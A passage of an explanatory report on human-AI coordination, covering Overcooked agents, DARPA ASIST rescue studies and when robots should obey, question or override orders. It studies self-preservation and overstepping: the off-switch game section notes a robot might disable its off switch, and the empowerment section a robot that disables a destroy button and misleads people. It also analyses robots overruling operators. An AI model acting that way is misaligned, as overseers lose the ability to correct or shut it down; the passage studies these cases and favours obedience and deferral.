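Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks work in the same kitchen for a joint score. A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook, puts it in a dish and serves it for 20 points. Each cook already knows the other's goal, but they can still collide, wait at different pots or both go for a dish. One of the five kitchen layouts is so cramped that the cooks easily block each other. Another is a ring, where they collide unless they agree on a direction, and in a third neither cook can serve a soup alone.

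Game-playing software often learns by *self-play*, practising with copies of itself. The researchers compared an agent that had practised with an imitation of people against agents that had practised by self-play or within a population of other agents. To build the imitation, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a neural network to predict the players' actions.

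Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the other two types. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, where the imitation was a poor copy of human play. In some cases, it and its human partner also outscored pairs of people.

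The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In the ring, they usually expected everyone to go in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. The human-trained agent used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route. Its advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

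Relying too heavily on one model of the partner also caused problems. Carroll and colleagues built a planning program that worked well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner. When they paired it with a second simulated partner, trained on different recordings, the program got stuck in loops.

### Preparing for an unfamiliar partner

The imitation may have helped simply because its erratic behaviour exposed the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety alone can help a lot.

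Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that each could settle on its own conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. They saved each agent before training, when it was half as good as it would become, and when it was fully trained. A final agent then practised with all 96 saved versions. Because these partners no longer learned, the final agent had to adapt to them.

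In a study with 114 people, this agent and its human partners delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with an imitation of people. Participants also preferred it. One said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved. The imitation was built from only five recorded games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier study, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap.

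When Strouse and colleagues removed untrained and half-trained partners from the machine's practice, average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation of a person, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. A machine can therefore learn to tolerate a partner's mistakes without modelling their causes, at least when the shared goal is fixed.

Strouse and colleagues' method is weaker when a person has a preference that the score doesn't capture. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with orders for both onion and tomato soup, where a person picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by this method added onions to the person's tomatoes, which produced worthless soup. All its practice partners had learned to maximise the same score, so training did little to teach it that a partner might insist on one ingredient.

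Independent training runs may also miss some of the conventions that people use. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) therefore trains an agent with partners whose conventions differ. In a trial with 25 people in the ring kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to beat people's average score with an expert human partner, though the result was only just statistically significant. The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned a single human-like one would have suited only some of them.

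### Predicting a person's habits

An agent that practises with varied partners learns to cope with many people, but it does not explicitly predict what a particular person will do. A noisy-rationality model does make such predictions, but once the goal is known, they depend only on the current situation. If someone takes a long route to work four days running, the model still predicts the short route on the fifth.

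Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the same formula to whole policies instead of separate choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here π is a policy, in effect a complete set of habits, and J(π) is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Good habits are more likely than bad ones, but a person keeps whichever habits they have. Each observed action therefore changes how likely each policy is, and so changes the prediction for the next action.

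In the example with two robots, suppose left and right are equally good for the operator. Noisy rationality gives each a probability of 50%, however often the operator has gone left before. Laidlaw and Dragan also assume that people rarely choose at random in a familiar situation. With the setting they use for this assumption, and only two possible actions, the probability of another left turn at the same junction is

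(0.2 + number of left turns so far) / (0.4 + number of turns so far)

This gives 50% at the start, 86% after one left turn and 95% after four. The software could then send its own robot right with some confidence.

The same approach can predict repeated mistakes. If an operator with an old map has turned right several times, the machine will predict another right turn, even without information about the map. The method takes the goal as given. It can help a second robot stay out of the way, but it can't show on its own whether the operator wants the valve or is mistaken about the route to the casualty.

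There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan use a neural network that takes the current situation and a set of random numbers as input. Each set of numbers produces one simulated person with consistent habits. Training favours simulated people who score well and differ from one another, and it needs no recordings of human play if the reward function is known. A second network learns from these simulated people to predict a person's next action from everything they have done so far.

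The researchers tested the predictions on recorded games between people in three kitchens. Noisy rationality did no better than random guessing. The new method did almost as well as a network trained on separate recordings of human play, although it was given less than three minutes of observations of each player.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested teamwork only with a simulated person. Agents trained with the new model scored higher than agents trained with noisy rationality, and nearly as high as agents trained with a model that imitated people. But agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from practice with varied partners, as in Strouse and colleagues' method, and not from learning an individual's habits during the game. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with a memory may have been harder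 to train.

| Training method | Who the agent practises with | Human recordings needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | None | Expects partners to share its conventions |
| Imitation | A network that copies recorded players | Yes | Works less well where the imitation is poor |
| Varied partners | Other agents at several levels of skill | None | Can ignore preferences that the score leaves out |
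| Prior over habits | Simulated people with consistent habits | None, if the reward function is known | Laidlaw and Dragan tested teamwork only in simulation |

These methods can be combined. The house-building assistant in Minecraft, for example, worked best after training with a model of people that combined imitation and planning. *CooT* (2025) instead trains a network to adapt to its partner based on their play together.

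Language models could give an agent general knowledge of how people behave in tasks it has never practised. Speed is one obstacle. Strouse and colleagues ran their games at five steps a second, while the language-model kitchen robot described earlier took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step. Even with faster models, it may make sense to use a language model to work out what a teammate is trying to do and a simpler program to avoid collisions.

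### Does guessing a person's next task help?

Overcooked tests coordination when the overall goal is known. In many missions, teammates share an overall goal but each chooses which part to do next. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested whether a robot should try to infer that choice.

In their online experiment, 196 people each worked with simulated robots to complete five or six tasks on a map as quickly as possible. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone. Other tasks needed both at once, and whoever arrived first had to wait. The partners could not communicate.

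Each participant worked with three robots. The *fixed* robot planned for the whole team at the start and changed its plan only when it had to. The *reactive* robot replanned each time the person reached a task, and the *predictive* robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice as soon as they made it. For the other half, it inferred the choice from the person's movement, using noisy rationality and Bayes' rule, and its best guess was wrong 27% of the time on average.

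| Robot | Time per round, compared with the reactive robot | Average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with the reactive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 seconds slower | 0.72 lower |
| Predictive, inferring the choice | 0.47 seconds faster | 0.91 higher |
| Predictive, told the choice | 0.69 seconds faster | 1.44 higher |

Inference therefore saved about two-thirds as much time as perfect knowledge, despite frequent errors. Liu and colleagues think that rapid replanning explains much of this. The robot always assumed that the person would follow the best plan after the current task. People often did not, but the robot replanned whenever they departed from that plan, so a wrong assumption did not last long.

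The experiment was forgiving in other ways. Participants only clicked on a task, and the software moved their figure there along a path that the researchers had curved to make the robot guess wrong at times, so the errors did not come from human slips or false beliefs. Every possible choice was on the robot's list and contributed to the mission. A wrong guess therefore usually meant a short detour, whereas in the damaged building it could leave a gas leak unattended. The robot that had to infer the choice completed slightly more tasks by itself than the one that was told, possibly because a wrong guess sometimes sent it to another useful task.

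### Inferring what teammates know

From 2019 to 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a much larger effort called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). According to DARPA's *ASIST*, the aim was to build agents that could infer people's goals and knowledge, predict what they would need and offer suitable help. Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* that the programme involved 320 people from 31 organisations. Six research groups built agents, all of which observed people on simulated rescue missions in Minecraft.

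In the first study, 57 people each played three ten-minute missions alone. They could rescue 24 low-risk victims worth 10 points each and 10 high-risk victims worth 30 points each, but the high-risk victims died after five minutes. The researchers taught some players the point values, taught others both the point values and how to use a device that detected victims, and taught the rest neither. The agents had to infer which training a player had received and predict whether the player would rescue the victim in view.

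Huang and colleagues (2023) compared three agents with three graduate students who watched the missions on video. Someone guessing at random would identify the training correctly a third of the time.

| Observer | Identified the player's training | Predicted the next rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Three human observers, on average | 62% | 67% |
| Agent 3 | 75% | 70% |
| Agent 6 | 64% | 76% |
| Agent 7 | 80% | 96% |

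The agents had some advantages over the students. They received the players' survey answers and an exact record of every action, while the students had to judge as the video played and could not replay it. If a student missed a victim, the researchers counted that as a wrong prediction.

Some errors arose because different knowledge led to the same behaviour. One player rescued only high-risk victims in the first five minutes, so an observer concluded that the player knew these victims were worth more. But the player had not been taught this and may just have known that they would soon die.

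The second study was harder because it involved teams. Sixty-four teams of three searched a building for victims in two 15-minute missions. Each player's map showed different victims and rubble, and some victims needed all three players to wake them. Players could leave numbered markers for one another, but the researchers gave one member of each team a different key, so a marker that meant "no victim here" to two players meant "regular victim here" to the third.

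The agents had to predict the team's final score and infer which map and key each player had. They also had to predict whether the player with the different key would enter a room after seeing a teammate's marker. This meant predicting how the player would act on a misunderstanding, much as a robot must when an operator has an old map.

Freeman and colleagues tested all six agents on 24 missions kept out of the training data. The agents nearly always did better than guessing, but human observers were more accurate on every measure. The gap was largest when the agents had to infer a false belief or predict an action that depended on one. No agent was consistently the best. The agents' estimates of team scores and false beliefs tended to improve during a mission.

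The two studies therefore differ on whether agents or people read players better. The tasks, the agents and the information available to the observers all differed, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to teamwork alone. The agents also predate the strongest current language models, which might do better.

### From prediction to advice

In a third study, agents advised teams of three during rescue missions. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these agents, which advised 13 teams. Other software gave it measures of teamwork, such as whether players responded to requests, but it had no model of the building or the rescue task. It used these measures to estimate how well the team was coordinating and motivating its members, then chose messages that it predicted would help.

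Teams with this agent had the lowest mission scores and were the least likely to finish tasks they started. They had also scored lower on tests of gaming skill beforehand, and their agent gave less advice than any other advisor, so its messages may not have caused the poor results. The same teams scored highest for collective effort, above even teams with a human advisor. Across all the experiments, teams with a human advisor did not score significantly higher than teams with none, which suggests that useful advice was hard to give in this task.

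Pynadath and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after each message. When the agent pointed out that a player was not responding to teammates, unanswered requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. But the agent sent this message when responses were unusually poor, so some improvement might have occurred anyway. When it suggested that someone help a player with many unanswered requests, the problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions. The number of such players had almost no relationship with the final score, so the problem may have been real but unimportant to the mission.

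Another paper from the programme, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, found that teams benefited when agents gave objective information to the right person at the right time, but that messages meant only to motivate people harmed team performance. Telling a player that a teammate has a different marker key could correct a false belief, which encouragement would not do.

By the end, the programme had recorded 1,160 games, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024). Adam Fouse of Aptima, the company that helped run the evaluations, said the agents' ability to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". He said AI as a real-time team member was "still in the future".

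### Teams and their best member

Research on decision-making has also produced disappointing results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites these results and adds that the combination beat its better member in only 30% of cases.

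This is a demanding comparison. If a person is right 70% of the time, a machine 90% and the two together 85%, the machine has helped the person a great deal, but the combination still counts as worse than its better member. The result is a good reason to let the machine decide alone if only accuracy matters and the machine can do the whole job. It is less relevant when the law requires a person to decide, or when neither can do the job alone, as in the Overcooked kitchen, where serving a soup takes both cooks.

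A human-machine team can be more accurate than either member only if the two make different mistakes and someone can tell who is right when they disagree. Suppose a person and a machine are each right 80% of the time, and the team picks the right answer in 70% of disagreements. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and they disagree 32% of the time, so the team is right about 86% of the time (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.7). If they tend to make the same mistakes, so that both are right 76% of the time and they disagree only 8% of the time, the team is right just under 82% of the time.

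Guo and colleagues developed a mathematical account of this effect and tested it on people and AI models that labelled images. They limit their conclusions to ways of combining answers that each side has already given, which excludes conversations that produce a new answer. The results also have little bearing on a robot that moves aside for a person or fetches something before being asked.

A team can also fail because the system cannot identify when to rely on the person. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, analyse systems that assign each decision to either a person or a model, which requires determining where each is more accurate. They show that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe, as a doctor may after years of treating the same patient. The same problem arises when an operator has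 heard by radio that a corridor has collapsed, and the system, which has only the map and sensor readings, cannot identify that it should defer.

Even a machine that knows when it is right has to persuade the person. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who ignores advice when confident and sometimes follows it when unsure. The chance of following it when unsure is

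r = 1 − (share of confident decisions in which the machine disagrees with the person)

For example, if the machine disagrees with 30% of the person's confident decisions, the person follows its advice in 70% of uncertain cases. If the machine is right in 90% of those uncertain cases and the person alone in 50%, together they are right in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of them. If the machine had never disagreed with the person's confident decisions, the person would always have followed its advice in uncertain cases, and together they would have been right in 90% of them.

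Amin and colleagues therefore train two models, one to agree with people when they are confident and another to help when they are unsure. They tested this approach using real data on people's accuracy and confidence, with their formula simulating how people respond to advice. It raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard model and 6% compared with a single model trained for team performance.

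In that model, the robot loses nothing by agreeing with a confident person, because the person would have ignored any objection. An operator with an old map may be just as confident but willing to turn back if told that the corridor is clear. A robot that agreed in order to keep the operator's trust would leave the false belief in place.

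## When to follow an order, question it or depart from it

A robot that has inferred the operator's goal will sometimes receive an order that does not serve that goal. If the operator seems to want to reach the casualty on the left but orders a right turn, the robot can obey, ask about the order or turn left anyway. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses what a robot can gain by disobeying and what goes wrong when its model of the operator is incomplete.

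### What disobedience can gain

In Milli and colleagues' model, the operator orders an action at each step, and the robot then decides what to do. They share the same reward function, but only the operator knows it, and the operator's orders are noisily rational. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each action, such as travel time and battery use, and the robot must learn the weights from the orders. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, how much more reward it earns on average than it would by following every order.

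The best robot provably averages the weights over everything it still considers possible, then takes the action that scores highest with those averages. If its model is correct, this robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, because it can always choose to obey. The two do equally well only if the operator is perfectly rational. With an imperfect operator, the robot can do better, but only by disobeying some orders.

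Suppose the operator has one fixed goal and gives orders at a series of junctions like the first one, where a wrong turn wastes two minutes. The two possible goals are equally likely at the start. With β at 1, 12% of orders are wrong. The robot follows the first order because it has no other evidence about the goal. At the third junction it goes with the majority of the three orders, which is right 96% of the time, while the third order alone is right 88% of the time. After many orders the robot has identified the goal and follows only the correct orders, so it obeys 88% of them overall from then on.

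A more erratic operator leaves more to gain, but also teaches the robot more slowly.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that serve the goal | 88% | 62% |
| Robot's correct turns at the third junction | 96% | 68% |
| Minutes saved at the third junction, on average | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Minutes saved per junction in the long run | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same pattern. They also show the price, since the robot's obedience falls as its advantage grows.

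### When the robot's model is incomplete

The proof assumes that the robot knows every feature the operator might care about. Suppose three corridors lead to the casualty in four, five and seven minutes, and the operator orders the robot into the five-minute one because its ceiling is sound. If travel time is the only feature in the robot's model, no weight makes this corridor the best, because a preference for short trips would favour the four-minute corridor and a preference for long ones the seven-minute corridor. The robot's best explanation is therefore that the operator prefers short trips and made a mistake, so it takes the four-minute corridor, which has a weak ceiling, however often the operator repeats the order.

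In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct list. For example, a robot that also considers the colour of the walls has one more way to explain an odd order, so it is slower to call the order a mistake. With enough orders, it learns that the colour doesn't matter and reaches the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

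The method of inference also affects whether a robot follows an order. *Maximum-likelihood* inference ignores any prior and picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. After a single order, it always picks weights that make that order the best action, if such weights exist, because larger weights of that kind make the order more probable. (The designer has to cap their size, or the probability would never reach a maximum.) A maximum-likelihood robot therefore follows any first order that is the best action under some weights.

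A robot with a prior may not obey its first order. If it starts 95% sure that the operator wants the casualty, a first order to turn right lowers this only to 72% at β = 1, and the robot turns left. Its decision also depends on the β it assumes. With a β of 3, it would consider a wrong order so unlikely that it would obey. In maximum-likelihood inference, a wrong β only rescales the weights, so the robot acts the same way. The robot with a prior does better on average if its model is right, but a robot using the cruder maximum-likelihood method starts by obeying the operator.

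This also gives the robot a way to check its list of features. For an initial period it obeys every order, and works out whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first. If the list is complete, it should nearly always find that it would have. If the operator keeps ordering the robot into the five-minute corridor, the robot keeps finding that it would not have followed the order. This suggests that a feature is missing, so the robot goes on obeying. In simulations with ten possible actions and a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and as well when none were.

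The check can't detect every gap. With only two corridors, either order is best under some set of preferences, so neither looks impossible. If an operator orders a right turn because of a radio report about the left corridor, the order would pass the check, and the robot might still overrule the next one.

### Giving the operator a veto

Milli and colleagues' robot can only obey or disobey. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) can also announce an action and wait to see whether the person stops it, instead of acting at once or switching itself off.

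Suppose the robot is considering forcing a jammed door. Doing so has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 points to the operator and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10, perhaps because it would bring down the ceiling. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. An operator who always judged correctly would let the robot force the door only if the result would be good, so deferring to that operator would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.

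If the operator judges wrongly at a rate e, in either direction, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4, so an operator who is wrong in three cases out of ten is still worth waiting for.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. When gains and losses are equal, a robot that thinks an action is probably good should defer whenever the operator is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

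| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect operator | Deferring pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The robot's reason to accept correction therefore shrinks as it becomes more confident. A robot that is certain defers only to someone who never errs. Larger possible losses strengthen the reason to defer. If the robot is 90% sure but a mistake would be worth −50, deferring is better until e reaches about 0.36. Delay weakens the reason to defer, although the game does not include it. If waiting for an answer reduced the value of deferring by 2 points in the original example, the threshold for e would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

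Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should not always defer. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a noisily rational person, and a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

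The slope is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and a correction means the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's choice depends on how good the action is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were pressed at random. A designer can strengthen the incentive by making the robot less certain, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

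All this depends on the robot's estimate of e, which may be wrong. Suppose the operator errs 10% of the time but the robot believes the figure is 45%. In the jammed-door example, the robot will act at once and earn 2 points instead of the 5 it would have earned by deferring. If the operator errs 45% of the time but the robot believes the figure is 10%, it will defer and earn 1.5 points instead of 2. As long as the operator errs less than half the time, the robot can lose up to 4 points here by wrongly acting, but at most 1 by wrongly deferring.

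That asymmetry reverses when the robot is 90% sure of the action, but then a good result depends on that estimate being accurate. If the true figure is 60%, a robot that overrides an operator who errs 15% of the time earns 2 points instead of 4.5. Errors in the two estimates are also likely to occur together. When the operator acts on information the robot lacks, the robot may count the action as a mistake, so gaps in its own knowledge make the operator look less reliable.

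The bell curve and noisy rationality are also simplifications. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls them typically unrealistic and solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. Even in the simple version, an operator's average error rate can be misleading. An operator who approves everything is wrong in the 40% of jammed-door cases that are bad, and deferring to that operator is worth the same as acting alone.

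Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game has only one source of information, the person's decision. A robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### What strict obedience protects

A robot that follows every order is predictable, so the operator can plan around it without guessing what it has inferred. In the earlier series of junctions, the robot that learned from orders eventually disobeyed 12% of them, and the operator would not know in advance which ones. An operator who expects to be overruled may also exaggerate or repeat an order, which the robot will misread because its model treats orders as straightforward requests.

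The robot also models the operator's goal as fixed. If the operator switched to the valve after five left turns, as in the earlier example, the robot would overrule the next four orders, whereas an obedient robot would change direction at once.

Obedience keeps responsibility clear, and an operator can reasonably object to answering for an action that nobody ordered. Departing from orders is also difficult, even for people trained to do it, as the company commanders in Shattuck's field experiment found.

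Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime. The case for obedience is stronger than in their model when the operator is present and able to reply, because the robot can often get the same benefit by asking a question as by disobeying. The case is weakest when an order rests on a mistake that the operator has no way to notice, as with the agent told to retry payments that had already gone through.

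### Rules for refusing

A robot can also check an order against a list of conditions without estimating how much the operator would value each outcome. *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, by Briggs and Scheutz, describes a robot built this way in 2015. According to Big Think's *Teaching Robots the Most Powerful Word in the English Language*, the robot first checks whether it knows how to carry out the order and is physically able to. It then checks whether it can do so now, given its other goals, whether the speaker's role gives them the authority to ask, and whether the action would break a moral or social rule.

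When the robot refuses an order, it says which condition was not met. Told to walk forward at the edge of a table, it refused, saying there was nothing to support it. The person promised to catch it, and it walked. The refusal worked as a question because the person could tell from the reason which fact the robot was missing or had wrong. An operator who hears "my map shows no way through on the right" can correct the map or the order.

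The condition about authority matters because many people may talk to a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* compares a robot that obeys everyone without question to a computer that runs whatever anyone tells it to, which would be destructive. The wording of a refusal also matters, according to later work by Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) on commands that could cause harm.

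Rules like these are easier to inspect than an inferred reward function, and an operator can learn them. But the robot applies them using its own model of the world, and they don't help it handle an order that is safe and permitted but wrong.

### Asking for confirmation

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the robot tries to preserve people's power to reach many possible goals instead of inferring their current one. For each goal, it calculates the probability that the person would reach it, reduced a little for every step of delay. It squares these figures, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who is sure to reach whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits of power. The robot still needs a model of how people with a given goal behave, so errors in that model remain a problem.

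This objective leads the robot to ask for confirmation. Suppose the person wants the robot to do either A or B, makes a mistake 10% of the time at each step, and loses 1% of the value with each step of delay. If a confirmation fails, they start again. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the results below.

| Requests for confirmation | Robot ends up doing the wrong thing | Probability of the right result, reduced for delay |
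|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.891 |
| One | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.14% | 0.958 |
| Three | 0.015% | 0.941 |

When the person's error rate is 10%, the robot should ask once and then obey. At 1% it should obey straight away, and at 30% it should ask twice. At 48% it should go back to asking once, because a very erratic person often fails to confirm the right order. Time pressure also reduces the number of requests. If each step of delay lost 10% of the value, a robot facing a 10% error rate should not ask at all.

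The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent, which isn't true of mistakes caused by a false belief. Repeating the question catches slips, but an operator with an old map will confirm the wrong turn every time. To catch that error, the robot has to include its own evidence in the question, as Briggs and Scheutz's robot did at the table edge.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that a robot generally increases a rational person's power by committing in advance to a fixed way of responding, because people plan better when they know how the robot will react. This gives the robot a reason to be predictable even when it doesn't know the person's goal.

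Some other consequences are less welcome. In Heitzig and Potham's simple model, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because its help would be permanently lost. The robot might also mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would make cooperation harder. Heitzig and Potham have analysed only small theoretical examples, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

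### When the operator and the commander disagree

So far the robot has served one person, but in a mission the operator may order it to go to the casualty while a commander orders it to close the valve. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that serve several people with different reward functions. The designer chooses how to combine these functions, for example by adding them up or by making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

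When the robot combines two people's preferences, each person may gain by misleading it. Suppose the robot can also inspect a cracked stairwell, and the two people value the three jobs as follows.

| | Casualty | Valve | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Commander | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 13 |

A robot that adds up the values goes to the stairwell, which is worth 6 to the operator. If the operator behaves as though the stairwell were worthless, its total falls to 7 and the robot goes to the casualty instead. The casualty is worth 10 to the operator, but the pair together lose a point.

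Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem from voting theory to show that this is hard to avoid. They look for schemes in which each person has one best way to behave, whatever the others do. When people care much more about the robot's later work than about what happens during their demonstrations, a non-random scheme qualifies only if it limits the robot to two possible courses of action or lets one person decide. In a small simulated grid, a person did best by demonstrating honestly to the robot when the other person's preferences overlapped with theirs, and by misleading it when the other person wanted something unrelated.

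Their partial remedy is to let people operate the robot themselves while it learns. An operator who pretends not to care about the stairwell then has to pass up chances to inspect it, which gives operators a reason not to lie. They show that such a scheme can come close to the best total, though they assume that every person's values add up to the same amount.

A chain of command gives one person the final say. This removes the operator's reason to mislead the robot, because the commander's order will prevail anyway. It is probably the better solution for a rescue team, which has no time for repeated demonstrations. But it works badly when the operator and commander disagree about facts. If only the operator has seen a collapse on camera, the two may still want the same result, and the robot can help most by telling the commander about the collapse before it follows either order.

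### Orders and intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

The same questions arise for language models, where the operator is usually called the user. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight.

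The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values and describes it as the foundation. Conflicts are settled by rank, much as a commander would settle them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new section covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want. That inference has limits, so although a user can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, the model should not adopt one on a guess that the user would like to hear it.

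*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that deals most directly with mistaken orders. The passage rejects purely literal obedience, which fails in cases people did not foresee, and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces the person's judgement with the model's. If someone is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can point out the likely consequences and help them reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. When it suspects that someone would not stand by a request on reflection, it should check with them.

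Milli and colleagues' best robot acts on its own estimate whenever that estimate conflicts with the order, which this passage forbids. OpenAI's rule, to raise concerns and then comply, gives up some of the reward in Milli and colleagues' theorem but leaves the decision with the person. That is a good tradeoff when the person can answer and the action can wait, as with an email, but the rule does little to help an operator who has stopped responding.

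Mowshowitz considers the revision similar in substance to the previous version and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and therefore don't show a model what to do in a hard case. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. When OpenAI tested several generations of models against earlier guidance, overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

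## Keeping the mission going when the operator errs

When there is no time to discuss an order, a machine needs other ways to stop an error from doing harm. In 1987, William Rouse and Nancy Morris proposed an *error-tolerant interface* for complex engineering systems. Its software identifies a possible error, such as an action that fits no known plan or procedure. It then classifies the error and chooses a remedy, ranging from continued monitoring, through feedback to the operator, to taking control.

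Wiener's 1993 report for NASA, *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, describes the defences against an error as a series of imperfect filters. Three independent filters that each miss one error in ten would together let through one in a thousand. If all three depended on the same faulty sensor, they would let through many more.

The table lists the main responses from mildest to strongest, using the example of the junction where the casualty is to the left and the leaking valve is to the right.

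| Response | What the robot might do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Keep watching | How long a remedy will still work |
| Warn | Report the gas reading | Which fact the operator may have missed |
| Compensate elsewhere | Send a second robot to the valve | What the mission needs and the operator is leaving undone |
| Blend inputs | Mix its own steering with the operator's | The operator's goal |
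| Limit | Slow down near a wall | The limit |
| Take over | Steer away from an imminent collision | That serious harm is near and the operator will not prevent it |

A stronger response does not always require better knowledge of the operator's goal, since a limit can work without that knowledge while blending depends heavily on it.

### Waiting and warning

Waiting does little harm if a remedy will still work later. Suppose the gas will reach a dangerous level in ten minutes and the robot needs four minutes to reach the valve. The operator has almost six minutes to notice the problem, or to show a reason for ignoring it, before the robot must act. Since both figures are estimates, the robot should act somewhat earlier.

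A warning can be enough when the operator is able to respond. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 pilot who became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016. The jet was 1,540 feet above sea level and descending at 9,400 feet a minute, about ten seconds from the water, when an alert sounded. The pilot recovered after losing another 110 feet.

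Some errors go unnoticed because the display makes them hard to see. Wiener quotes a pilot's report of an approach to Atlanta, in which the captain turned a knob to set a heading and accidentally pushed it in. This switched the autopilot from following the runway's radio beam to holding a heading. The steering bar stayed centred because it now measured heading, and the drift was too small to see on a 20-mile map. The other pilot noticed the problem just as a controller called to say the aircraft was drifting towards a parallel approach. Wiener's remedies include "error-evident" displays, which make a wrong input more obvious.

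Warnings lose their value if most are false. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm detects 99% of dangerous approaches but also sounds on 1% of safe ones. It will give about ten false alarms for each real one. Wiener reports that early ground-proximity warnings in airliners had a high false-alarm rate, and that crews were sometimes unsure what had triggered them. Even so, he considers the systems highly effective overall.

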